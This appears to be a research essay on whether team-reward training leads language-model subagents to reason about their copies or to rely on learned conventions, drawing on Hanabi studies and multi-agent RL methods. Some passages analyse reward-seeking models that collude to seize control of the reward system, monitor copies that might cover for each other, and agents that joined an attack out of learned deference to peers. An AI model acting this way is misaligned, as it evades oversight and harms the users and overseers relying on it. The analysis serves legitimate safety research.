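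Another exception can arise when the reward depends on an overseer's beliefs rather than the actual payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who doesn't look into the closed box may see the agent one-box, conclude that the box is probably full, and give a high score. But if she already knew *p*, she would learn nothing more about the box from one attempt, and would favour two-boxing even if she reasoned by EDT. Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that try to maximise an overseer's score, and finds that the overseer's decision theory can describe their behaviour in some situations and the agent's own in others. This matters for language models because another model often scores them. The exception does not apply when a program computes the reward from the actual payoffs.

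### Models that pursue reward

These results concern which actions become more common in training. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Alex Mallen, who writes for Redwood Research's blog, also argued in 2026 that a model trained in settings like these will probably generalise to CDT if it is a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker is a model that pursues reward itself, or something very close to it such as the grader's score, and does the user's task as a means to that. Training has strengthened whatever earned more reward on the current episode with the copies' behaviour held fixed, so a model whose goal is reward on the episode would probably weigh its options the same way in new situations.

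The argument holds only if training produces a reward-seeker, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, calls plausible but far from certain. A single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and training may reinforce it on many different tasks. But a collection of narrower motives could earn the same reward, and a model with those motives might have no general way of reasoning about copies.

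Mallen also gives a reason to expect exceptions. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. A causal reasoner gains nothing by paying once she is in town, so she doesn't pay, and a driver who foresees this leaves her behind. *Fitness-Seekers* considers a similar deal between parts of one model that help each other seize control of the reward system, where those that end up in control could later reward those that helped. In theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal reasoners, who would not reward the helpers. But by then they would give up almost nothing by doing so, and Mallen thinks that a little concern for the others, or a habit of accepting deals that require little and benefit everyone, would be enough to make them do it. If so, a general tendency towards CDT would show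 mainly where cooperation requires a real sacrifice.

How a reward-seeker would treat its copies depends on which of them share its reward. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can span several transcripts. If a developer trained the malaria search on a team reward, all eleven transcripts from one attempt would be one episode. A subagent that sought reward on the episode would aim for a good joint table, as would its teammates.

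A copy with a separate reward is outside the episode. Suppose one instance monitors another and earns its own reward for reporting misconduct. *Fitness-Seekers* predicts that a reward-seeking monitor would usually report its copy, because covering for the copy would risk the monitor's reward and gain the monitor nothing. The prediction does not hold if the misconduct is so subtle that developers would not recognise it even when told, or if the copy can persuade the monitor not to report it. A model trained in teams might therefore cooperate reliably with its own team and still treat every other copy as a causal reasoner would.

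### A causal reasoner on a team

A causal reasoner that cares about the team's total already cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. A theorem by Emmons and colleagues extends this to games in which the best action depends on what the copies do, because if no similar shared strategy would give the team a higher total, no player can raise the total by changing strategy alone.

The example of ten subagents each deciding whether to check a software library shows how the proof works. Suppose each checks with probability 0.1, and one more check would add a net 2.9 points on average. If all ten raise their probability by 0.001, the chance of exactly one extra check is about 1 in 100, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000. The team's gain is therefore almost exactly a hundredth of 2.9 points. The smaller the increase in probability, the less it matters that extra checks might coincide.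 So if one subagent could gain by checking more, the whole team could gain by all checking very slightly more, which means the shared strategy was not the best one nearby.

At the best shared probability, about 0.23, there is a 10 per cent chance that none of the other nine copies checks. One more check then gains 10 points with probability 0.1, or 1 point on average, the same as the point lost by checking. A causal reasoner with correct beliefs about its copies therefore has no reason to check more or less often.

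Ratifiability connects the theorem to the results on Newcomblike problems. Bell and colleagues observe that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable if and only if both players following it is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with individual rewards, the best shared policy is to cooperate, but the only ratifiable one is to defect. When all the players receive the same payoff, the theorem implies that the best shared policy is also ratifiable, which removes the conflict that pushes a learner towards defection.

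The theorem's assumptions fit real teams only roughly. Every player must receive the same payoff, so the theorem doesn't cover a subagent that also receives an individual reward for its own batch. Players who share a strategy must be interchangeable, at least before they learn their positions. Each must be able to shift a tiny amount of probability onto any single action, which a language model choosing among a few options can approximately do. Training must also reach a local optimum, and developers may be unable to tell how close it has come. Even if the payoffs differ slightly or the strategy is slightly off the optimum, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its own strategy.

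Where the assumptions hold, a team reward can remove the incentive to defect without favouring EDT or FDT. Training on the score alone would not favour a reasoner that chooses for all its copies over a causal reasoner that can correctly predict what its copies tend to do. This is much weaker than Mallen's conclusion about reward-seekers, since it gives CDT no advantage either. A preference for causal reasoning in a team-trained model would have to come from the rest of its training, such as games against copies with separate payoffs, or from beliefs it already had.

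### Where correct beliefs come from

The causal reasoner in the checking example needs a very accurate estimate of how often its copies check. If it thinks they check 20 per cent of the time instead of 23, it expects one more check to add a net 0.34 points, so it always checks. One subagent making this mistake would do little harm. But its copies have the same weights and similar prompts, so they are likely to make the same mistake, and if all ten check, the team scores 0 instead of 7. The theorem doesn't cover such joint changes, because it considers only a single player changing its strategy.

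Even with correct beliefs, a causal reasoner at 0.23 is indifferent between checking and not checking, so CDT gives it no reason to check with that probability in particular. Always checking would seem just as good to it, but the team would score lower on average if all ten copies did that. A reasoner that chooses one rule for all its copies has a reason to pick 0.23, because every other rule gives the team a lower average score.

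On a familiar task, training can supply what is missing, because it moves the policy towards 0.23 whatever the subagents believe about one another. On a new task, a causal reasoner could look for a belief that stays true when all its copies hold it and act on it. The checking game has only one such belief when nothing distinguishes the subagents, so an instance that knew the rules could work it out without treating its own choice as evidence. Consulting its own habits may be less reliable. The Kimi note suggests trying to estimate by introspection how often one plays paper in rock-paper-scissors.

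Many games allow more than one self-consistent belief about what a copy will do. In the coordination game that Bell and colleagues describe, two players with the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. Both get 2 points if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. Choosing *a* a third of the time is also ratifiable, but it earns only two thirds of a point on average. A causal reasoner that expects its copy to choose *b* should choose *b* too, and its expectation will be right. A reasoner that treats its choice as deciding for both players will pick *a* immediately.

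In this task, whether training on the team's score favours reasoning about copies depends on how often the model already reasons that way. Suppose it initially chooses *a* 20 per cent of the time, and only when it reasons that its copy will choose as it does. Those attempts usually meet a copy that chose *b*, so they average 0.4 points, while attempts that choose *b* average 0.8. The update therefore makes this superrational reasoning rarer, and training can remove it, even though the team would earn the maximum if every instance used it. If the model initially chooses *a* more than a third of the time, training makes the reasoning more common.

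Emmons and colleagues found that learning algorithms often get stuck in this way. They generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, and ran two algorithms ten times each on every game from random starting points. A single run matched the best solution from all twenty runs between 24 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the type and size of game. The best of ten runs matched it at least 87 per cent of the time. A developer who can afford several runs may therefore get a good equilibrium without any instance reasoning its way to one, although training a large model ten times would be very expensive.

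The same experiments give another reason to doubt that teams will keep relying on a shared random choice. In games with entirely random payoffs, the best shared strategy randomised in 36 to 60 per cent of cases. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a strategy is usually fragile if players can change their strategies at the same time in different ways. In the checking task, for example, the team does better if one subagent checks a little more often and another a little less. Numbering the subagents lets them arrange this, which copies with identical prompts cannot do.

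## The case that training produces cooperative habits and conventions instead

A team of copies can score well without any member thinking about copies, as long as something else determines who does what. In the library example, a team whose orchestrator names one checker earns 9 points, compared with about 7 for the best shared probability, and the subagents only have to follow instructions. Messages, shared files, role prompts and learned conventions can also substitute for predicting a copy, and a team reward strengthens any of these methods that raises the score.

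### Substitutes for prediction

Suppose the orchestrator names a checker in half of its attempts and doesn't in the rest. The attempts with a named checker score about 9 and the others about 7, so their advantages relative to the average are about +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the orchestrator name a checker more often. The subagents then meet fewer situations in which predicting a copy's choice could increase the reward, so there is less pressure on them to learn to predict one another.

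Developers also supply conventions by hand. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's account of its research system, lists what each subagent needs from the lead agent: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

Agents that can exchange messages can ask instead of guessing. *TeamGym* (2026) trained two policies on one team payoff, one for a coordinator and one for the participants it can question. It tested them on 26 problems built from MAUD, a dataset of merger agreements. In 20 of these before training, and in all 26 afterwards, the coordinator questioned every participant and every participant sent a public message. The score, judged by a language model, rose only from 5.12 to 5.58 per cent, so the extra communication looks more like a habit than a response to what each case needed.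 It seems to have been more useful on a contract problem, where the trained coordinator asked one participant about the permissions IBM gave its customer and another about a right the customer gave IBM. The untrained team's decision covered rights granted in only one direction. *TeamGym* cautions that this single example doesn't show that the two policies had to adapt to each other.

A shared file works like a message that can be read later. If ten subagents reach the library question at different times, the first can check and record the result in the file so the other nine don't have to, which again earns 9. If all ten open the file at once, they all find it empty and are back to guessing, unless the software lets only one of them claim the job.

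Role prompts give copies different roles, and each role may then need only a simple rule. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training teams on one outcome reward, also allows copies to have different roles.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* shows how simple such rules can be. Every role in its teams received the score of the final answer. On maths problems, an aggregator that saw three answers scored close to a plain vote among them after training. Whenever a synthesizer wrote only an answer, it returned the workers' most common one. An evaluator learned to send back attempts that had run out of space, but always retrying those attempts did about as well at two of the three model sizes. The generator that worked with this evaluator learned to finish a first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and to complete the others when they came back. This is a real division of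 labour that a model trained alone did not acquire, but it helped most when the two roles had separately trained weights and so weren't copies of each other.

In the study's other two designs, several instances solved the same problem in parallel and another instance combined their answers. In both, a model trained alone and then placed in every role matched or outperformed the jointly trained team. Whatever the team reward had taught the members about one another helped no more than ordinary skill at maths and programming. However, the tasks required little coordination, since each worker attempted the whole problem. The models were also small, with at most four billion parameters, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

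### Private conventions in Hanabi

Agents can also use conventions to coordinate without help from a prompt or an orchestrator. The classic evidence comes from games and predates teams of language models. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) begins with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

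Copies trained together settle on one of the nine levers worth a full point. Suppose their shared policy happens to pull lever 3 on 12 per cent of attempts and every other lever less often. A player that pulls lever 3 matches its partner 12 per cent of the time, more than with any other choice, so the update strengthens lever 3 until both players always pull it. They earn the full point without either reasoning about the other. A separate training run may settle on lever 7 instead. Players from different runs who each favour one of the nine levers match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The best choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. The Other-Play training method finds this lever by shuffling the interchangeable labels separately for each player, so a preference for lever 3 brings no advantage.

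Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, is a much harder test. Players have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team tries to build a stack of each colour in number order, for at most 25 points, and the game ends after three wrong plays. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of several methods, then scored each agent with its training partner (self-play) and with agents from other runs of the same method (cross-play).

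| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard method with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The rules and the literal content of a hint are the same in both columns, and every agent plays very well with its own partner. But agents from different runs attach different further meanings to a hint. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. A few misreadings like this end the game. Human partners had similar trouble with a leading self-play agent. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 9.15 points with it and 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent.

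The drop in cross-play scores shows that the agents relied on private conventions, but it doesn't quite show that they had no model of their partners. An agent that predicted its partner by simulating itself would also do well with a copy and badly with a stranger, because it would expect the stranger to read hints as it does. Habit and self-simulation would therefore produce the same pattern of scores. Habit is a much more likely explanation, though, because these agents were small networks with no language, and nobody could tell them who their partner was.

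Later work found that a team reward need not lead to private conventions. The first-level agents in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) learn to read earlier actions only for their literal content. In three-player Hanabi they scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, against 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. Without conventions, the first-level agents scored about 3.5 points lower with familiar partners and about 3 points higher with unfamiliar ones.

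*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from raising a standard algorithm's entropy bonus, a term in the update that keeps the policy's choices varied. With a small bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, and five-player teams scored 24.09 and 0.32. With a larger bonus, two-player teams scored 24.48 and 24.45, and five-player teams scored 23.32 and 21.27. One training setting can therefore determine whether a team develops private conventions or ones that separately trained teams also use. Agents can also remain compatible when the game's program changes. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents with eleven versions of a program for another game, Yokai. The agents scored 4.85 with partners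 trained on other versions and 4.89 with separately trained partners from their own version.

Agents that are compatible may still use conventions, if every run arrives at the same ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, therefore look for conventions directly. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculate the chance that it fails given only the hints and the visible cards, and compare this with how often such plays really fail. First-level Off-Belief agents failed 1.57 percentage points less often than the calculation predicted, fifth-level agents 21.68 points less, and human players 26.16. (The humans came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions.)

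Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents from making plays that relied on particular conventions. Blocking one convention had little effect because the agents partly made up for it with plays in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one alone added up to only 0.77. A team that copes after losing one habit may therefore be relying on another habit rather than on reasoning.

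### Deference as a learned habit

In an August 2026 post on AI swarms, Redwood Research argued that subagents rewarded for their team's performance may learn to accept redirection, comply with peers' requests and copy peers' behaviour, and may carry these habits into other settings.

This might happen in the malaria search. The orchestrator tells a subagent to drop the conference reports and search a trial registry. If the subagents can exchange messages, another subagent may ask for its search terms, and others may copy a trick for downloading records in bulk. Following instructions, sharing information and copying methods all tend to raise the joint score, because in training every teammate works on the same task for the same reward. A subagent that stopped to ask whether a request was legitimate would usually lose time and gain nothing. The same readiness to cooperate would do harm when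 a peer is mistaken or is doing something the user never authorised. It might partly explain why so many OpenAI agents joined the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Redwood's argument assumes that OpenAI trained its subagents on a reward for team performance, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. Anderson's report that OpenAI partly attributes its agents' deference to subagent training makes training of this general kind more likely, but doesn't show which reward OpenAI used. Rewarding each subagent individually for carrying out the orchestrator's instructions could teach deference just as well.

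A habit of deference should also apply more widely than reasoning about copies. An agent might trust a teammate's request because it would only have made such a request itself for a good reason. That reasoning gives it no grounds to trust another company's model. But an agent that complies out of habit may obey anything that appears where its teammates' messages usually appear.

### Where habits fail

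Habits can fail outside the circumstances that formed them. Suppose training has taught ten numbered subagents that number one checks the library. On a longer job, the orchestrator starts a second group, numbered eleven to twenty. None of them is number one, so nobody checks and the group earns nothing. If they instead worked out the best probability of checking for all of them to use, they would earn about 7, and if they all saw that the lowest number present could take over the job, they would earn 9. A team that always decides who does what by message has the same problem when the messaging tool is missing.

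Differences between prompts can also break a convention. If all the subagents use print dates, every malaria trial falls in exactly one batch. But the orchestrator might tell the subagent for 2015 to 2019 to use online dates because its database lists no others. The trial that appeared online in December 2014 and in print in March 2015 then ends up in neither table. If the subagent for 2010 to 2014 knew about this instruction, it could work out that it would leave the trial out if given the same instruction, and so include the trial in its own table.

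Some evidence suggests that such failures are common. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that agents which learn to communicate from scratch develop protocols suited to their own tasks and training partners, which limits how well the protocols transfer. *NestRL* (2026) tested a language-model agent, without training it for the task, on preparing recipes with a partner. The agent did well when the partner could make every recipe, since it could choose one and let the partner follow, but it struggled when it had to infer which recipes the partner could make. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents often continue with an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly changed course.

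Goel and colleagues' remedy is to add an explicit prediction module, which infers what the partner is doing and interrupts the agent's plan when the partner's actions contradict that inference. This supports the claim that agents can get more reward by predicting their partners than by relying on habit. It is weaker evidence that team reward teaches agents to reason about copies of themselves, because the researchers built the module rather than relying on team reward to produce it. The module also predicts the partner from the partner's own actions, so the partner doesn't need to be a copy.

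How strongly training would favour prediction depends on how often the usual aids are missing. Suppose one task in fifty comes without an assignment, and reasoning about teammates adds 7 points on that task while habit adds none. The average gain is 0.14 points per task. If the reasoning uses time and tokens worth 0.2 points on every task, training will discourage it, unless the model learns to reason this way only when the aids are missing. Laboratories that train on unusual or badly specified team tasks would create more pressure to predict teammates.

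### Telling a habit from reasoning

If a team's score falls when one copy is replaced with a different model, that alone is little evidence that the members were reasoning about copies of themselves. *TeamTR* (2026) swapped the smallest member of a jointly trained team of three language models for a larger, newer one. Performance on the AIME24 maths problems immediately fell by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered with further training. The members had been different models from the start, so the fall can't have come from mistaken reasoning about copies.

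The test becomes informative if the experimenter also varies what the agent believes about its partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that would suit this well. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. Either player can also opt out for a small reward. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong, so removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points.

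Suppose a team of copies has learned that a lit lamp means "cat", and that the replacement model reads the light the opposite way. Alice's choices and the resulting scores would then be:

| Condition | Alice acts from habit | Alice reasons about her partner |
|---|---|---|
| New partner, Alice not told | Signals, −10 | Signals, −10 |
| New partner, Alice told | Signals, −10 | Removes the wall, 5 |
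| Same partner, Alice told it is a different model | Signals, 10 | Removes the wall, 5 |

Only the conditions in which Alice is told her partner is a different model can distinguish the two explanations. The false statement in the last row is especially useful because the partner is unchanged, so any difference must come from what Alice was told.

Hayler and colleagues ran something close to the reverse of this test, on language models with no team training for the game. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The light then conveys nothing, so a Bob who guesses would average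 0 points. GPT-5.2 was evidently not following a fixed habit, since its behaviour changed when it was told about its partner. But if it was relying on its copy to find the same signal natural, it had no consistent view of what that signal was.

Irrelevant wording also affected the models. When the researchers renamed the signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue", GPT models removed the wall more often, although the payoffs were the same. A test on a team-trained model would therefore need a control sentence about something that doesn't matter, such as where the partner's server is. It would also need games unlike those in training, because a model could have learned to play safe whenever a prompt mentions a different model.

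## Which agents are trained, and on whose reward

A team's result can shape how subagents reason, or which conventions they follow, only if training updates the subagents' own actions. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, can split a job among as many as 100 subagents, and Zhang considers it the clearest public example of trained orchestration. But Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, so the team's result could not shape the subagents in this way.

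### Kimi's frozen subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, which are weights saved earlier in training. Their reports enter the orchestrator's context much as search results would. A full team update sums a term for every instance, while PARL's update includes only the orchestrator's term.

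The report gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. One is credit assignment, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents worked well. The other is that training the orchestrator and subagents together tends to be unstable, presumably because the orchestrator would have to adapt to subagents that keep changing.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms. The main one scores the final answer. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because orchestrators in training tend to fall back on doing all the work themselves. This bonus alone would encourage an orchestrator to start subagents needlessly, so the third term rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish. The weights on the second and third terms shrink to zero during training, leaving only the score for the final answer.

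Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in each attempt, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose nine of the ten subagents in the malaria search take 12 steps each and the tenth takes 30. If the orchestrator takes one step, the search uses 31 critical steps out of 139 total steps. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce the critical steps to 15. The orchestrator therefore learns from the limit to balance the batches, but the subagents learn nothing from it.

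On broad searches, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its item-level F1, a score lowered by both wrong and missing entries, was 79.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for the single agent. Because both comparisons are with a single agent, they don't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from that of having subagents at all.

The report's chapter on the swarm doesn't describe a later stage in which the subagents learn too. The only change it mentions is that Moonshot starts with small subagents to save computation, then moves to larger ones. For the next version, K2.6, Zhang cites a maximum of 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, and a preview of a feature that coordinates agents from different companies. Those figures describe what the product can run, so they don't show whether Moonshot changed the training.

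If the subagents are frozen, each attempt has only one trained instance, so training doesn't reward that instance for choosing as if it were choosing for all its copies. The subagents' policy stays the same however the trained instance's policy changes, so it is correct to treat their behaviour as fixed. In the library example, suppose each frozen subagent checks with probability 0.1, which earns 5.5 points on average. Joint training could raise the probability to 0.23 and the average to 7. An orchestrator trained alone can't change the subagents' policy, but it can learn to name a checker and earn up to 9.

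The orchestrator may still learn to predict its subagents, and when they run on an earlier checkpoint of the same model, it is predicting an older version of itself. At first, its own behavior is a good guide to theirs. That guide becomes less reliable as training moves the orchestrator's weights away from the checkpoint, so remembering what subagents usually return would be safer.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the finished model serves as both orchestrator and subagent, the orchestrator works with subagents that differ from the ones it trained with. The updates that improved the model's planning as an orchestrator also changed how it behaves as a subagent, and no training attempt tested that change. If the deployed copies cooperate well, that is a side effect of training the orchestrator or a result of some other part of the model's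 training.

A developer could reduce the mismatch by periodically replacing the frozen checkpoint with a newer one. This would resemble the repeated retraining that Mandal and colleagues analysed, in which each round treats the behaviour left by the previous round as fixed. The orchestrator's changes would eventually reach the subagents, but no update would credit the orchestrator for that effect.

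### Designs in which the subagents learn too

At the other extreme, *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent and its subagents as a single model with four billion parameters. The subagents search the web. The lead agent can only start subagents, up to ten at a time, and combine their findings into a table. The reward is mainly the F1 score of the table's cells, with small bonuses for correct formatting and for opening at least one page, and a small deduction for excessive length.

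The method computes each attempt's advantage as the original GRPO does and applies it to every token from every agent. This is almost exactly the situation in which a team reward could favour reasoning about copies. The main departure is that, when the final table is properly formatted, Xu and colleagues leave out of training any agent that exceeded its limit on turns or context, a filter similar to the one Li and colleagues used.

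On WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 such tasks, the trained team clearly did best:

| Item F1 (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 |

Training added 8.8 points to the team's score and 8.0 to the single agent's, which suggests that most of what the team learned was not specific to teams. The trained team also made about 84 searches per task, compared with 23 for the untrained team and fewer than 4 for the trained single agent, so some of its gain may come from looking at more pages.

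In another experiment that supports this reading, Xu and colleagues put the trained model in one role and the untrained model in the other, then swapped them. Both arrangements improved item F1 over the untrained team by similar amounts, and using the trained model in both roles improved it most. The trained agents evidently helped even teammates that weren't copies of them.

The subagents may also have had little reason to think about one another, because the lead agent's prompt requires it to make every subtask independent of the others. If it succeeds, a subagent gains nothing by predicting what another copy will do. The shared reward could in principle favour reasoning about copies, but mainly on tasks that the lead agent had divided badly.

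In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) train separate models for the main agent and the subagent, both starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model. They argue that sharing one set of weights makes it harder for planners and searchers to specialise. Their example of a shared design is MATPO, a 2025 method that trains one model as both planner and worker. Wu and colleagues group MATPO with WideSeek-R1 and say that existing joint training gives every agent the same team advantage.

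Under Hong and colleagues' method, called M-GRPO, the main agent's reward is nine tenths correctness and one tenth format. A subagent's reward is a mixture:

- 0.1 for valid format
- 0.4 for the correctness of the main agent's answer
- 0.5 for the quality of the subagent's own work, as judged by a language model.

Output in an invalid format scores zero. With these weights, a subagent scores 0.6 for excellent work in a failed attempt and 0.5 for worthless work in a successful one. An action that lowers a subagent's judged quality by 0.1 is worth taking only if it raises the team's chance of a correct answer by at least 12.5 percentage points. Hong and colleagues chose this balance because they expect a heavier weight on the team's result to make the signal too noisy, and a heavier weight on quality to produce subagents that please the judge without helping the team.

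The method compares the main agent's score only with those of main agents in other attempts at the same question. It compares each subagent call with all the subagent calls across those attempts. The number of calls varies, so the method randomly duplicates or drops some until every attempt has eight. All the subagents run on one set of weights, so the team's share of the reward could favour reasoning about copies among them. It couldn't favour such reasoning between a subagent and the main agent, because they run on different weights. The main agent can also include earlier findings in the prompt for a later call, which leaves the later subagent with less to guess.

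Training both models produced higher rewards than training only the main agent, and a single trained agent did worst. Training both also outperformed training only the main agent on three public benchmarks. Hong and colleagues report these results as curves without a table of scores, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement is.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* describes MAGRPO, another 2025 method, as computing group-relative advantages centrally. Advantages based on the joint result can favour reasoning about copies only if the agents also share weights, which is a separate design choice.

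### Why the team's score is a noisy signal

Suppose the malaria table counts as correct only if all ten subagents complete their batches correctly, and each does so 90 per cent of the time. The team succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. In a typical failed attempt, eight or nine of the ten subagents do their part correctly, but a team reward gives all of them a negative advantage.

On average, the team reward is still higher when a subagent completes its batch. A subagent that completes its batch belongs to a successful team about 39 per cent of the time, and one that fails never does. But it takes many attempts to detect this difference, because the reward also varies with the results of the other nine subagents.

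Shared weights help somewhat, because one attempt by ten subagents provides ten examples for the same policy. But if the subagents' contributions simply add up and vary independently, the team's score has ten times the variance of a subagent's own score, which cancels the benefit of the extra examples. The attempt then trains the policy about as precisely as an attempt by one subagent scored on its own work. Giving each of the ten its own score would be like having about ten times as much data. But individual scores leave out a subagent's effects on its teammates, and those effects are what might make reasoning about copies worthwhile.

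Wu and colleagues measured how much the method of assigning credit matters. They started from a 124-billion-parameter model that had already learned to delegate by imitating example transcripts, then trained it further in three ways. They tested each version on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, and had another language model judge the subagents' reports.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical steps |
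|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both roles, team credit | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both roles, filtered credit | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

Giving every subagent the team's advantage reduced the share of helpful reports by almost six percentage points. If the signal was too noisy for subagents to learn to write useful reports, they would probably also have struggled to learn something as subtle as reasoning about copies of themselves. But the study used only four attempts per question, and a laboratory with more computation could run more attempts to average out more of the noise.

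Training only the main agent also lowered accuracy, whereas Hong and colleagues found it better than training a single agent. The mismatch that Wu and colleagues describe may explain part of this difference, since it can't arise when the two roles have separate weights and the subagent stays the same after training. The studies also used different models, data and comparisons.

The most accurate version used LEAD-RL, Wu and colleagues' own method, which uses a judge to decide whether each subagent's report receives the team's advantage. The judge is given the question, the reference answer, and the subagent's instructions, report and evidence, but not the team's final answer. It labels each report helpful, harmful or neutral. A helpful report receives the team's advantage only if that advantage is positive, and a harmful report only if it is negative; otherwise they get zero. A neutral report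 always receives the team's advantage. If the judge's confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

The higher share of helpful reports under this method should be discounted somewhat, because the same model judged reports in training and in the evaluation. The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on those judgements, but it was only one point over imitation. Before any of this training, the team answered 58.0 per cent of the questions correctly, so nearly all the improvement came from imitating transcripts, with no team reward.

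Filtering also weakens the pressure on subagents to take account of one another. Suppose two subagents investigate the same clinical trial and both report it accurately, but no one examines another trial and the attempt fails. Under plain team credit, both would receive a negative advantage, which discourages whatever led them to the same trial. The filter protects both from this penalty if the judge finds their reports helpful. The judge's instructions classify duplicated work as neutral, but it considers at most two reports at a time, so it will often miss the duplication. Some pressure remains because subagents that divide the work well are more often on successful teams and therefore receive more positive advantages.

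Noise is not always the main problem. In one test in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, three instances answered the same maths problem and an aggregator combined their answers. Late in training, the instances were less accurate than a model trained alone even when each was scored on its own answer, and the gap was larger under the team reward.

### One set of weights or several

The same study gives the most detailed comparison of shared and separate weights. It trained three kinds of team on maths and on programming, at three model sizes. It trained each combination twice, once with a single adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model) shared by every role, and once with a separate adapter for each role, for a total of 36 training runs.

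Teams with separate adapters learned faster than teams with a shared adapter in nearly every pair, and reached a higher peak in most. The shared-adapter teams mostly failed to outperform a model trained alone and then placed in every role. They scored 6.1 to 11.6 points below that model on maths at the largest size, and 2.7 to 3.4 points below it on programming at the middle size. They came closest on programming at the smallest size, where the three teams ranged from 0.8 points below it to 1.9 above.

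Only one design, a generator and an evaluator with separate adapters, passed the test on maths at every size. At each size, it also scored about 8 points higher on maths than a single answer from the model trained alone, but on programming at the largest size it scored 3 points lower.

Sharing an adapter did make training more stable. At the middle size on maths, all three teams with separate adapters got worse after their peak, while those with a shared adapter stayed at theirs over the same number of steps. Shared teams learned slowly partly because of how the algorithm weighted the roles. In the voting team at that size, the aggregator had a disproportionate influence on the shared weights because its outputs were much shorter than the voters'. After the researchers corrected for length, the shared team learned almost as fast as the separate one, reached about the same peak, and then declined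 in the same way.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a team with a searcher and a generator. One shared adapter did slightly better early on, perhaps because each role benefited from what the other had learned. Separate adapters then overtook it, and their lead kept growing as the roles specialised. Developers have some reason to separate roles for performance alone, at least with small models and few roles.

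Even with separate adapters, these teams still contain copies. The three voters share one adapter, as do the three workers in the design with an orchestrator. The workers are therefore copies of one another in both versions, and the comparison changes only whether they are also copies of the orchestrator. If a team reward does teach parallel workers to reason about one another, separating the roles could even help, because the workers' adapter would no longer also be trained for the role that combines their answers, which dominates the update when the roles share an adapter.

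Developers also decide how much the subagents' experience counts in a shared update. In an attempt with ten subagents, WideSeek-R1 averages over all eleven agents, so the subagents together have ten times the lead agent's weight, before accounting for differences in gradient size. LEAD-RL divides the subagents' weight by their number, so ten subagents together count as much as one would. It then scales their combined weight relative to the main agent's by a factor that changes during training. Training can therefore shape the subagents' behaviour much more strongly in one team than in another, even when both teams run the same model and receive the same final reward.

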